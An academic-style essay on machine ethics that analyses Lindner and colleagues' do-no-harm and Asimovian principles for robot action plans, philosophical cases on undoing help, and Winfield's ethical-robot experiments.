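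In one thought experiment, a villain's machine is about to give someone a painful shock, and the more weight on its scale, the worse the shock will be. The scale holds seven one-pound weights. A bystander can take a weight off for free only if she puts one of her own on; otherwise she must pay a large fee. She wants a blue weight that is on the scale, so she swaps her red one for it, and the total stays at seven pounds. Deigan thinks this is permissible, even though her red weight contributes to the pain. He also thinks it makes no difference if she takes the blue weight off first. In that case the total goes from seven pounds to six and back to seven, much as the patient goes from wounded to healthy and back to wounded.

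In a companion case, the bystander stops the villain from giving the shock and then gives the victim an identical shock herself. The victim again ends up as if the bystander had never come, but this time Deigan thinks the bystander acts wrongly. A rule that only compares the victim's outcome with what would have happened without the bystander must treat the two cases alike.

Deigan solves this by assessing each harm separately. His rule forbids making any particular harm worse on balance. When the bystander swaps weights, she adds nothing on balance to the one shock, which was coming anyway. When she replaces the villain's shock with her own, she is responsible for all of the new shock, and preventing the old one doesn't offset it.

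In the patient's case, whether the machine breaks the rule then depends on whether the two wounds are one harm or two. If they are two, the machine caused all of the second and breaks the rule. If being wounded is a single harm that stopped for a while, the machine's net contribution to it is zero or better. Deigan requires that an offset harm be going to happen whatever the person does. After the treatment, no wound is going to happen unless the machine causes it, so the reopened wound looks like the replaced shock. The same reasoning applies to the beam.

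Deigan acknowledges a gap in this argument. The two shocks can be exactly alike, and he finds it unclear why swapping one for the other should wrong the victim if swapping two weights doesn't. He also leaves open what counts as a single harm. A planner with one "wound" variable would have to give the two wounds different names before it could apply his rule.

The surgeon's incision is one good reason to look beyond the single act. Deigan compares his rule to the wrong of breaking a promise, where neither making the promise nor any one thing done instead of keeping it need be wrong in itself. Persson and Savulescu find it absurd that someone could be forbidden to withdraw aid that he was free never to give. If every helper had to carry on forever, fewer people would start helping.

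That argument is strong while the man is still holding up the beam, but weak once he has put it on the floor. Presumably he was allowed not to help because of the effort or danger involved. Both are over once the beam is on the floor, and he can then leave her free by walking away.

A surgeon's incision is acceptable because the treatment requires it. Deigan notes that a doctor may not amputate your leg for his own modest benefit, even if he then saves your life by an unrelated procedure. The passer-by's good and bad deeds are no more connected than the doctor's, since he needed to move the beam to get the wrench but didn't need to put it back.

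Hanna's examples, which also appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that neither a person's whole record nor her present choice is enough to determine what she should do. In one, a woman has poisoned a teapot in the morning, and a man will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. She could instead save five strangers from drowning. If only her present choice mattered, she should save the five, but it seems that she must warn the man. In another, five people are about to drink the poisoned tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a narrow path. Driving over him would leave her with one killing on her record instead of five, but it still seems wrong.

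Persson doubts that anyone can justify this mixture. He finds it mysterious that our present actions should have special importance, and he thinks it somewhat self-indulgent to care more about our own wrongs than about other people's. Unruh (2021), in *Letting Climate Change*, treats such cases as an unusual kind of allowing harm and adds that a person's agency matters in its own right. If Hanna's judgments are correct, a neutral or even a good record doesn't make it permissible to harm someone now.

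The passer-by would have a much better defence if the beam had been propping up a wall. Suppose that once he has moved it, the wall starts to topple onto two other people, who will be pinned just as the woman was, and he can stop it only by putting the beam back across her legs. Judged alone, that act pins one person to spare two, which Foot's view would seem to forbid. But together with his earlier act, it leaves all three as he found them and removes a danger that he created. Many people would probably let him do it. His excuse is the danger to the other two, however, and the man with the wrench has no similar excuse.

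### How people classify a removed barrier

Most of this debate rests on philosophers' own reactions to cases. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports two experiments with members of the public in the United States, recruited through the online platform MTurk. Each experiment divided 240 people into eight groups of 30, and each group read a different short story. In every story a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. In some, John pushes the cart. In others he fails to put a rock in its way, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, or takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart. In half of the stories John knows what will happen and could easily act otherwise, and in the other half he has no way of knowing.

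When people had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", the removed rock fell between the other two cases. The odds of choosing "allowing" were 3.66 times as high as for the pushed cart, and about a ninth as high as for failing to place a rock. In the second experiment, people could also choose "enabling harm". When John was innocent, 19 of the 30 people who read about a removed rock chose "enabling". When he knew what he was doing, 11 chose "enabling", 10 "doing" and 9 "allowing".

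Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling harm is a category of its own, but the case of the pushed cart makes that less convincing. When John pushed the cart without knowing that Tom was there, 16 out of 30 people called that "enabling" too, although it is a textbook case of doing harm. Some people may have used the word as a milder verdict on John because he wasn't to blame. Cushman and colleagues had already found in 2008 that people are more likely to describe conduct as doing harm if they think it morally bad.

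John didn't put the rock there, so even the removed-rock story differs from the beam case, in which the passer-by undoes his own help. Experiments in which the same person finishes helping and then undoes the help are hard to find. We therefore have little evidence on whether the public would judge the passer-by more harshly than a man who walked on, or whether a minute of freedom before the help was undone would affect their judgment.

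A study by Kahneman and Tversky suggests that the wording of such an experiment could matter a great deal. They asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die under the same plan. The wording changed whether people saw the deaths as losses or as lives not saved. Similarly, the woman under the beam has either lost her freedom or failed to gain it, depending on whether the story starts after or before the passer-by lifts the beam.

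Kamm replies that the right baseline doesn't depend on wording, because it is whatever would have happened if the person had not intervened, except where several causes would each be enough to produce the outcome. This doesn't settle whether the passer-by's intervention was his whole visit or only putting the beam back.

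## The do-no-harm principle for whole plans, 2018 to 2020

A rule for planners can test every part of a plan, rather than judging only the passer-by's whole visit or only his last act. Lindner and colleagues proposed such a rule, the do-no-harm principle. It forbids a plan if some harm remains at the end that would be absent if the machine had left out some of its actions.

Lindner and colleagues presented the do-no-harm rule at a workshop in Delft in June 2018. Their slides describe a household robot whose goal is to keep the children quiet while their parents are away, and the goal is met because the children are dead. A conference paper followed in 2019, and a journal version, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans*, in 2020. The definition discussed here is from the 2019 paper.

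### From one action to a plan

The rule grew out of work on single actions. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel described software that lets a robot assess an action under several ethical principles. They called an action a "but-for cause" of an outcome if both occur and the outcome would not have occurred without the action.

In a plan with many actions, the question becomes what would have happened without some of them. Let π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩ be a plan that ends in state sₙ, and let u(v=d) be the moral value of the fact v=d. The plan is permissible if and only if, for every fact v=d and every shortened plan π′:

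if sₙ ⊨ v=d and u(v=d) < 0, then s′ₙ ⊨ v=d

Here π′ is any sequence made by replacing some of the actions in π with the empty action ε, and s′ₙ is its final state. A plan fails if any of these sequences ends without one of the harms present at the end of the plan.

The rule considers each harm separately, so a large benefit can't make up for a small harm. Pulling the lever in the trolley problem breaks the rule because the man on the sidetrack would be alive without it, even though pulling raises the total value from −4 to 4. The shortened plan doesn't have to reach the goal. The goal here is for the five people to survive, and they die if the bystander doesn't pull the lever, but Lindner and colleagues still count the man's death against her plan. A harm therefore breaks the rule even when a machine can't reach its goal without it.

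If leaving out one action makes a later one impossible, the machine skips the later one too. For example, if it has to pick up a scalpel before it can cut, leaving out the first step means it also skips the cut, and the wound stays closed. Ordinary planning rules would instead make the whole sequence invalid, leaving no final state to compare.

Lindner and colleagues' formula for a skipped action contains a small error. It sets the next state equal to the current one, which, read literally, also cancels any outside event due at that step. Suppose a robot fetches a bandage and then hands it over, just as a falling branch injures the patient. If the robot hadn't fetched the bandage, it would skip the handover, and the formula would also cancel the branch's fall. The injury would then appear avoidable, and the robot would fail for having fetched the bandage. Benninger replaces a skipped action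 with ε, so the branch still falls and the robot passes.

Lindner and colleagues also changed their wording slightly, from "deleting" actions in the 2018 workshop paper to replacing them with ε in the 2019 conference paper. If deleting an action moves the later ones earlier, the two wordings can give different verdicts. Suppose a machine polishes its casing in the first step, while an event opens the wound, and raises the shield in the second, when it is too late. If we delete the polishing, the shield goes up a step earlier and prevents the wound, so the plan fails. If we replace the polishing with ε, the shield is still late, so the plan passes under the later wording even though the machine wasted the step in which it could have prevented the wound.

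### Why the rule needs every combination

It would be simpler to compare the plan with doing nothing, or to leave out one action at a time. Neither is enough.

If a robot closes a wound and then cuts it open again, comparing its plan with doing nothing shows no harm, because the wound is open at the end in both cases. Leaving out one action at a time does show the harm, since the wound stays closed without the cut. But that test fails when a robot puts two doses of poison in someone's tea, each enough to kill. Leaving out either dose makes no difference because the other still kills the victim, who survives only if the robot leaves out both.

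A slightly longer version of the reopened wound gets past both simple tests. The wound is open at the start, and the machine treats it, cuts it and then cuts it again. The three actions give eight versions of the plan, counting the original:

| Actions left out | Wound at the end |
|---|---|
| None | open |
| Any one action | open |
| The treatment and either cut | open |
| Both cuts | closed |
| All three | open |

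Only one of the eight shows that the machine could have avoided the harm. If a planner used only the two simple tests, a machine could get a forbidden plan accepted by adding a second, pointless cut.

Lindner and colleagues use a different example to argue for checking combinations of effects when they define a companion rule about harm used as a means to a goal. An electric light and a candle both illuminate a room, so removing the effect of just one leaves the room lit. They also explain why removing all the effects would be wrong. If someone presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it. The two doses of poison work like the light and the candle, and the reopened wound is a little like the toggle switch. The work needed to check so many combinations is a separate problem.

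However, the combinations cover only the machine's own actions. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* (Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues, 2022) describes two factories that discharge waste into a village's water supply, a lake. One factory makes connected speakers and the other makes life-saving medicines. Either discharge is enough to leave the village without drinking water, and automated agents start both factories at the same time. If one machine ran both factories, its plan would fail the do-no-harm principle. With a separate machine for each, the other factory's discharge is an outside event. Neither machine could save the water by leaving out its own discharge, so both plans pass even though the village loses its drinking water. The paper's own definition of causation counts both discharges as causes.

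An outside event can excuse a single machine in the same way. In one of the dilemmas in the HERA paper, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. This passes the do-no-harm principle because he would drown anyway when the boat sank. Many people would accept that verdict because throwing him overboard saves the other three. But a machine that pushed him overboard for no reason, from a boat that was going to sink anyway, would also pass. The same problem arises with the SS officer whose colleague would have tortured the prisoner in his place.

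### The six plans under the rule

Lindner and colleagues don't use the one-wound model, but the definition settles all six cases.

| Test plan | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated wound | passes | there is no action to leave out |
| Unrepaired cut | fails | without the cut, the wound stays closed |
| Repaired cut | passes | no harm remains at the end |
| Reopened wound | fails | without the cut, the wound stays closed after treatment |
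| Unpreventable wound | passes | there is no action to leave out |
| Preventable wound | passes | there is no action to leave out |

The reopened-wound plan has four versions. Only the version that keeps the treatment and drops the cut ends with the wound closed, and that one version is enough for the definition to reject the plan.

Only the final state counts, so the repaired cut passes without any comparison. Benninger points out that a planner using the rule can't discard a plan as soon as it does harm, because a later step may undo the harm and make the whole plan permissible.

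The do-no-harm principle considers only what would happen if the machine left out some of its actions, so it doesn't rule out harm that the machine could have prevented by doing something more, such as raising the shield in the preventable wound. The stricter Asimovian principle, from the same 2019 paper, covers that case. Doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle, whatever happens to other people, so a machine can always comply if it is allowed to give up its goal.

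### How it compares with the 1994 rules

Lindner and colleagues point to two differences between their rule and Weld and Etzioni's 1994 rules. The 1994 rules accept a harm at the end if it was there at the start, but Lindner and colleagues' rule doesn't allow a machine to heal a harm "just to reintroduce it later on". Their rule does allow a machine to cause a harm and then heal it, which dont-disturb forbids. They add that a modeller can make their rule forbid this too by keeping a permanent record of the harm.

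This is accurate for Weld and Etzioni's formulas, but their informal wording forbids any action from making the protected condition false, so it already rules out the reopened wound. Across the six plans, that wording and the do-no-harm principle give different results only for the repaired cut.

The comparison also leaves out outside events, where the difference from the formulas is just as large. By its formula, a machine fails Restore even for a wound it could not have prevented. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate the problem with comparing only the first and last states. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the trolley changes course, that comparison attributes the death to the bystander who can divert the trolley. Under the do-no-harm principle, the death doesn't count against the bystander, because the hitman's victim is dead in every version of the plan.

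The do-no-harm principle also gives a more consistent verdict on the reopened wound. The 1994 verdict depends on whether the user orders the treatment and the cut together or separately, but under the do-no-harm principle a plan that includes the cut fails either way. Splitting the work can still matter when a plan makes a cut and then repairs it, because a user who orders the cut as a separate job gets a plan that ends with an open wound.

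This steadiness brings back the problem with scratch files, which Weld and Etzioni's formula lets a softbot create and then delete. If a missing file counts as harm under the do-no-harm principle, a plan that creates a file and then deletes it fails, just like a plan that treats a patient and then cuts them. The modeller can avoid this by giving the absence of a scratch file a value of zero, since every fact has its own value. But the modeller must then decide in advance which files matter, whereas Weld and Etzioni wanted one constraint to cover them all.

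### Forbidding the relapse but not the neglect

The do-no-harm principle forbids the machine to heal a patient's wound and then inflict it again, but allows it to leave the wound untreated. She ends up with the same wound in both cases, but under the forbidden plan she is healthy for a while.

The stated reason for forbidding the plan is that the treatment leads to a state from which the next action does harm. This is persuasive as far as it goes, since it would be odd if treating the patient gave the machine permission to injure her later. The rule does not imply that neglecting her is better than treating and then cutting her. It implies only that the second plan contains an objectionable action the machine could leave out, while neglect contains none. The machine can comply by treating the patient and stopping there, which is better for her than either.

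But sometimes the machine can't stop there. Suppose a robot brings a portable heater to a tenant's cold room for the evening and collects it at bedtime because another tenant needs it. Nothing about this is cruel, but if "the room is cold" is a harmful fact, the plan fails, since the room would stay warm if the robot left the heater there. A plan that never brings the heater passes, so a robot that had to obey the rule would do better not to bring it. The rule thus forbids lending people things they need, and Persson and Savulescu's complaint about aid that nobody may withdraw applies fully here.

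The result is even stranger for the passer-by whose rescue makes a wall topple. His plan fails if he lifts the beam and then puts it back to stop the wall, because the woman would be free had he left out the second step. It also fails if he leaves the beam on the floor, because the wall then pins two people. Under the rule, he should never have touched the beam. But if he makes a new plan after lifting it, and that plan treats the falling wall as an outside event, doing nothing passes and putting the beam back fails. The rule then requires him to let the wall pin two people to spare one, although he created the danger.

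I think these cases count against the rule as a complete test of a plan, but less against its verdict on the original patient, because the machine that cuts her has no competing need to meet, such as keeping another tenant warm or holding up a wall.

### Who gave the help, and why it ended

The rule does not depend on who gave the help. If a nurse closes the patient's wound, which is an outside event in the model, and the machine then cuts it open, the plan fails because the wound would be closed without the cut. The plan fails for the same reason if the machine gave the treatment itself. The result is also the same whether the heater belongs to the robot's owner or to the tenant. The rule has no counterpart to McMahan's distinction between taking back your own safety net and taking someone else's.

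Whether a plan passes does depend, roughly, on whether the help needs continued effort. Suppose the heater runs only while the robot holds down a switch, and the room cools whenever the robot lets go. If the robot holds the switch for an hour and then does nothing, its plan passes, because leaving out the hour of holding wouldn't make the room warmer at the end and there is no other action to leave out. Foot and McMahan would also call this allowing harm. But if the robot has to act to end the help, as when it wheels the heater away, the plan fails, which is closer to Quinn's view.

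The modeller partly decides whether ending the help counts as an action. If the model contains an action called *release* and the switch stays down until the robot performs it, letting go violates the do-no-harm principle, even though the tenant has the same warm evening and cold night as in a model without that action.

The do-no-harm principle applies regardless of the goal, so the machine's reason for undoing its help doesn't matter. The word "just" in the paper's phrase about reintroducing harm suggests that the harm is brought back for no purpose, but the definition also forbids bringing it back for a purpose. The companion rule, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, does take purpose into account. It forbids a harm that remains at the end if that harm was a means to the goal. The test is whether the goal would still come about if some of the actions no longer had the harmful effect.

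This makes matters worse for the reopened wound, because the rule permits a pointless injury and forbids one with a medical reason. The goal in the test plan is blank, so nothing can be a means to it, and cutting the patient for no reason passes. If the machine instead reopens the wound to remove a swab it left inside the patient, and has no way to close the wound again, the plan fails because the open wound is a means to removing the swab.

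### A treatment that helps only partly

So far the wound has had only two possible values. Suppose instead that it can be severe, mild or closed, worth −2, −1 and 0. It is severe when the machine arrives, and the only available treatment makes it mild.

Suppose a machine treats a wound that would otherwise be severe, and the wound ends up mild. The plan fails the rule because the harmful fact "wound is mild" holds at the end and would have been false without the treatment. Leaving the patient with a severe wound passes. The 2019 paper doesn't discuss this case, but the result follows from the published definition. A medical robot under this rule would have to withhold any treatment that reduced an injury without curing it.

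The definition goes wrong because it tests only whether the same harmful fact would still hold, not whether something worse would replace it. The problem can't arise when a variable has only two values, since the only alternative to an open wound is then a closed one. People in the paper's examples are either alive or dead, but the formalism also allows variables with more values and harms of different sizes. Benninger's planner has the same flaw, because it counts a harm as preventable whenever the variable has a different value in the shortened plan. The Asimovian principle has it too, since every plan that fails the do-no-harm principle also fails the Asimovian one.

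In the 2018 paper, Lindner and colleagues explain their rule as a guarantee that leaving out actions will "never reach a less harmful state", which hints at a better test. The treatment passes this test because leaving it out leads to a more harmful state. But if "less harmful" refers to the total value of a state, pulling the lever in the trolley problem also passes, and they reject that plan in both papers. A repaired rule has to compare a mild wound with a severe one without also weighing one person's death against five.

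One way is to replace the three-valued variable with two separate yes-or-no facts, "the wound is at least mild" and "the wound is at least severe", each worth −1 when true:

| Wound | At least mild | At least severe | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | true | true | −2 |
| Mild | true | false | −1 |
| Closed | false | false | 0 |

The treatment now makes "at least severe" false and leaves "at least mild" true. The only harm left at the end is "at least mild", which would be there without the treatment too, so the plan passes. If the machine instead turns a mild wound into a severe one, "at least severe" is true at the end and would be false without its action, so that plan fails. This repair, like the flaw, is derived from the 2019 definition and doesn't appear in the paper. It requires every action that makes the wound severe to make both facts true, and every action that closes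 the wound to make both false.

A plan that heals a wound and then reopens it still fails the repaired rule. So does a plan that completely cures a severe wound and then makes a mild cut, although the patient ends up better off. That seems right if the cut served no purpose. But giving a drug that cures a severe illness and leaves a mild rash also still fails. The rash is a different harm, which the patient would have avoided without the drug, and the rule doesn't let the cure make up for it.

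Another fix would be to change the rule instead of the model, so that a plan fails only if some shortened version gives a variable a better value than the harmful one it has at the end of the full plan. The treatment would then pass, because severe is worse than mild. Pulling the lever would still fail, because the man on the sidetrack would be alive if no one pulled it.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) gives a later version of the principle that does not use shortened plans. In this version, a plan causes a harmful fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This rules out the two doses of poison and the reopened wound. It also rules out cutting a wound that was open all along, which the 2019 rule allows because the wound would be open even without the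 cut.

The simpler test depends more heavily on how the modeller writes down the actions. In the 2019 trolley model, pulling the lever only changes the lever's position and the tram kills the man, so under the 2022 test the bystander would not have caused his death. Krarup and colleagues get the verdict they want by listing the death as a direct effect of the pull. Sarmiento and colleagues object to models of this kind because these models represent pulling a lever in much the same way as shooting someone.

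Partial relief also fails the 2022 test if "wound is mild" is an effect of the treatment. Splitting the wound into two facts fixes this only if the modeller leaves "at least mild" out of the treatment's effects. Under the 2019 rule, listing it wouldn't matter, because the wound would be at least mild with or without the treatment.

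## The Asimovian principle and avoidable harm, 2019 to 2020

The do-no-harm principle allows a machine with a bandage to stand beside a bleeding patient and do nothing, because its plan contains no action that it could have left out. In their 2019 paper, Lindner and colleagues covered such cases with a stricter rule. They named it the Asimovian principle because it includes the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law. The rule does not appear in their 2018 workshop paper.

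The do-no-harm principle compares a plan with shortened versions of itself, whereas the Asimovian principle compares it with everything else the machine could have done. A plan π that ends in state sₙ is permissible if and only if, for every fact v=d:

if sₙ ⊨ v=d and u(v=d) < 0, then no alternative plan π′ ends in a state where v=d is false

Every harm that remains at the end must therefore be one the machine could not have avoided. The alternative plan may be longer or shorter than π and may use completely different actions.

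| Test plan | Do-no-harm | Asimovian | How the machine could have avoided the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated wound | passes | fails | treat the wound |
| Unrepaired cut | fails | fails | do nothing, or treat the wound after the cut |
| Repaired cut | passes | passes | no harm remains |
| Reopened wound | fails | fails | treat the wound and stop |
| Unpreventable wound | passes | passes | it could not |
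| Preventable wound | passes | fails | raise the shield |

The two principles disagree about the untreated wound and the preventable wound. The first patient was bleeding before the machine arrived and the second is hurt by an outside event, but in both cases the machine could have acted to leave the patient without an open wound. Asimov's wording left it unclear whether someone who is already bleeding "comes to harm", and the Asimovian principle assumes that she does.

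Unlike the do-no-harm principle, the Asimovian principle forbids both neglecting a patient and healing her only to cut her again. However, it can't rank the two, so it doesn't reflect the view that reopening the wound is worse than never treating it.

### Why a permitted plan also passes the do-no-harm principle

Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm principle permits every plan that the Asimovian principle permits. If a plan permitted by the Asimovian principle ends with no harm, it also satisfies the do-no-harm principle. If it ends with some harm, no alternative would have avoided that harm. The alternatives include the shortened versions of the plan, so these all end with the harm too, which is what the do-no-harm principle requires. The do-no-harm principle also permits some plans that the Asimovian principle forbids, as in the case of the untreated wound.

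The proof works only if every shortened plan ends in a state that the machine could really have reached. The faulty formula for skipped actions can break this condition because it also cancels outside events. The formula appears in the copy of the paper on Lindner and colleagues' group website, but the text published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence corrects it by replacing a skipped action with the empty action. With the faulty formula, the robot that fetches a bandage before a branch falls would be a counterexample. The Asimovian principle permits its plan because the robot cannot stop the branch, but the do-no-harm principle would reject it.

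### Whether an alternative must reach the goal

The definition refers to an "alternative plan", and earlier in the paper Lindner and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions that the machine can carry out to reach the goal. On a strict reading, a harm is therefore avoidable only if the machine could have avoided it and still reached its goal. We can't tell from the six test plans whether this is the intended meaning, because their goal is blank and every sequence of actions reaches it.

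The trolley model does settle it. Its goal is for the five people to survive, and the bystander can achieve that only by pulling the lever in the first step, which leads to the one man's death.

If alternative plans are allowed to miss the goal, pulling the lever violates the Asimovian principle because the man would have lived if she had done nothing, and doing nothing violates it because the five would have lived if she had pulled. Lindner and colleagues also report that "no morally permissible plan exists" under the principle.

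If alternatives must reach the goal, pulling the lever passes, because every sequence that saves the five begins with a pull and ends with the man dead. That would contradict the paper's verdict and break the proof, since the do-no-harm principle forbids the pull. When Lindner and colleagues work out how hard the principle is to check, they describe a procedure that discards the original goal and searches for any course of action that makes the harm false, so an alternative need not reach the goal.

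Only one phrase suggests otherwise. In the 2018 introduction, Lindner and colleagues mention comparing a plan with "alternative plans reaching the same goal". They were discussing how to judge plans in general and had not yet proposed the Asimovian principle. The 2019 introduction omits "reaching the same goal".

The strict reading would permit pushing a big man off a footbridge to stop the tram, since in the paper's model of that case there is no other way to save the five. A robot with orders to deliver lunch by noon could pass a bleeding patient if stopping to treat her would make it late. Any harm that the goal made necessary would count as unavoidable, so the robot's orders would take priority over people's safety, the reverse of Asimov's ranking.

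Still, the strict reading has some appeal. Suppose a surgical robot's goal is to remove an inflamed appendix, and the operation leaves a scar that counts as a harmful fact. The strict reading permits the operation, while the intended reading forbids it because the patient would otherwise have no scar. But the intended reading also forbids leaving the appendix in, because the inflammation was avoidable.

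### Two patients and one dose

The surgical robot has no permissible option because the principle judges each harm separately. In the simplest example, two patients, Ann and Ben, have the same illness, and a machine has one dose of the cure. If it treats Ann, Ben is ill at the end, and it could have avoided that by treating him. If it treats Ben, the same is true of Ann. If it treats neither, it could have avoided either illness. All three plans violate the principle, although the machine could not have cured both patients.

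Let U be the set of harms that hold at the end whatever the machine does. Every plan ends with all the harms in U, and the Asimovian principle permits exactly those plans that end with no others. A permissible plan therefore exists exactly when the machine can avoid all the avoidable harms at once. With two patients and one dose, U is empty but every plan leaves somebody ill, so no plan is permissible.

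The harms don't have to be equally bad. If Ann is dying and Ben has a headache, and a drug could cure either but not both, the machine isn't allowed to give it to Ann, because it could have cured Ben's headache. The principle fails in the same way whenever avoiding one harm means accepting another, however small, so a hospital robot without enough time to treat all its patients would very often have no permissible plan.

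*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey, objects that a do-no-harm principle gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable. This is only partly right for Lindner and colleagues' version, which always permits doing nothing. In the single-dose case, it permits all three options, including leaving the dose in the cupboard. The Asimovian principle permits none, so neither rule requires the machine to treat somebody.

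A deadlock can also occur with a single patient, if her wound is severe and the only available treatment makes it mild. The Asimovian principle forbids treating her, as the do-no-harm principle does, but it also forbids doing nothing, because treatment would have made "wound is severe" false.

Splitting the wound into "at least mild" and "at least severe" works here too, since the treatment then passes and doing nothing still fails. But the split doesn't solve the case of Ann and Ben, because their illnesses are separate harms.

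### Ways out of the deadlock

One repair is to compare whole sets of harms, so that a plan fails only if some alternative ends with fewer of the same harms and no new ones. The machine would then have to treat Ann or Ben, because leaving both ill is worse than leaving one ill, but it could choose either. This is often called a Pareto comparison, and Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) had already included a Pareto principle in their HERA software.

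Comparing sets ignores how bad the harms are. The machine could cure Ben's headache and let Ann die, because neither outcome's harms include the other's. The comparison would also permit pulling the lever, so permitted plans would no longer be guaranteed to pass the do-no-harm principle. A modeller could require plans to pass both the comparison and the principle. The machine would then have to treat one of the two patients, and the bystander would have to leave the lever alone. But if a drug cures a severe illness and causes a mild rash, only withholding it passes both tests.

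A rule could instead count harms and fail a plan if some alternative leaves fewer. This gives the same result for Ann and Ben, but in the trolley problem the result depends on how the modeller divides up the facts. Lindner and colleagues use a single variable for the five people, so each option leaves one harm and both pass. With a variable for each person, doing nothing leaves five harms and pulling the lever leaves one, so the bystander must pull it. Benninger's planner already counts avoidable harms, but only to decide which unfinished plans to explore first. It still rejects any finished plan that has an avoidable harm.

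Whether the number of people affected should matter is an old question in ethics, and Lindner (2016) had raised it for robots in *How To Count Multiple Personal-Space Intrusions in Social Robot Navigation*. He asked whether a robot should pass too close to one person to avoid passing too close to several, and proposed four ways of combining the intrusions.

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, study the same problem in a more general form. They call it a moral conflict when no plan satisfies all of an agent's values. The agent can then either keep a set of values to which no other can be added, or keep as many values as possible. Both methods leave ties and may treat "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" as equally good values to keep. They therefore sort values into ranks and consult a lower rank only when the higher ranks leave a tie.

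This ranking also includes the agent's own goals, whose place depends on what Grandi and colleagues call the agent's degree of morality. They suggest limiting this degree to settings where a robot's goal can't override its safety values. The strict reading of the Asimovian principle, by contrast, amounts to ranking the goal first.

If harms were ranked, Ann would not have to die to spare Ben a headache. But no number of lower-ranked harms could then outweigh a higher-ranked one, so preventing a single death would justify any number of broken legs.

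The remaining option is the 2019 paper's utilitarian principle, which is to add up the values of all the facts and choose the best total. It accounts for both the number and the severity of harms, but it requires the bystander to pull the lever and would also require her to push the man off the footbridge.

| Rule | Ann and Ben equally ill | Ann dying, Ben has a headache | Trolley model |
|---|---|---|---|
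| Asimovian principle | nothing permitted | nothing permitted | nothing permitted |
| Comparing sets of harms | treat either | treat either | pull or do nothing |
| Counting harms | treat either | treat either | pull or do nothing; with five separate facts, pull |
| Ranking death first, then comparing sets | treat either | treat Ann | pull or do nothing |
| Adding up values | treat either | treat Ann | pull |

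Comparing sets, counting and ranking all agree with the Asimovian principle whenever it permits any plan. A permitted plan leaves only the harms in U, and every other plan leaves those and possibly more, so the permitted plan is best by all three methods. They differ only in how they handle a deadlock, when the principle permits no plan. Adding up values is a larger change because it also counts good facts, which can outweigh a harm that the machine could have avoided.

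### A robot between two people in danger

A physical robot had faced a similar problem five years before the Asimovian principle. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator to predict what would happen to itself and others after each of about 30 possible next actions. The robot ran these simulations every half second, looking ten seconds ahead. The danger was a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, and other robots stood in for people.

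Winfield and colleagues give a simplified example in which each outcome scores 0 if it is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. The robot may therefore move into the path of someone heading for the hole, because a collision is less dangerous for her than a fall. Winfield and colleagues note how closely this matches the First Law, but they don't suggest that it makes the robot ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

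With one person in danger, the robot succeeded in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two towards the hole at the same time, from equal distances. Winfield (2014) gave the exact counts on his blog:

| People saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

These match the paper's figures of at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%. In the 14 failures the robot had time to save one person, but it started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. Small differences in starting times and positions caused most of the successes, since the robot sometimes detected one danger first and committed to that rescue before detecting the other.

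As with the single dose, the robot could save either person but usually not both. Here, though, its rule always permitted some action. The trouble was that two actions were about equally good and the robot chose again every half second. Comparing sets of harms or counting them would not fix this, because both rules also leave a tie. The robot would need to pick one person and keep to that choice. A reader commenting on Winfield's post pointed out that robots in Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn* break exact ties at random and then act without further hesitation. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing because they thought ethicists, rather than engineers, should decide it.

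Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the system in a simulated world of 25 squares, with the hole in the middle. Their version added up the harm to all the humans to minimise the number hurt. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, to prove that the robot would choose an action it expected to end with a human in the hole only if every other action would too. This property is close to the Asimovian principle for a single action, except that it concerns whether *anybody* will fall, not whether a particular person will. Considering the humans together avoids the deadlock, and adding up the harm makes the robot treat two falls as worse than one.

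Even so, the second human fell into the hole with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. It couldn't yet tell that anyone was in danger, because the humans had not moved. Dennis and colleagues also point out that the system considers only one action at a time, so it can't foresee that a harmless-looking move will leave it with only bad options. A rule for whole plans can account for such moves, provided the planner knows what the humans will do.

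*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) moved the work to humanoid robots with a separate "Ethical Layer". In four experiments the robot kept a single stand-in human from harm, so the problem of two people in danger did not arise. Lindner's group did not pursue the Asimovian principle in its later work on explaining plans. Krarup and colleagues use deontology, utilitarianism and a do-no-harm principle, but not the Asimovian principle. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that he didn't expect any for some years.

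## What it costs to check a plan, 2018 to 2022

Even a robot with a perfect model of its surroundings would need time to check whether a plan is permissible. Lindner and colleagues analysed how this time grows for each of their rules. A rule against actions that are bad in themselves can be checked in only one pass through the plan. They call the do-no-harm check "surprisingly hard", and the Asimovian check is probably harder still.

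### Short proofs and long searches

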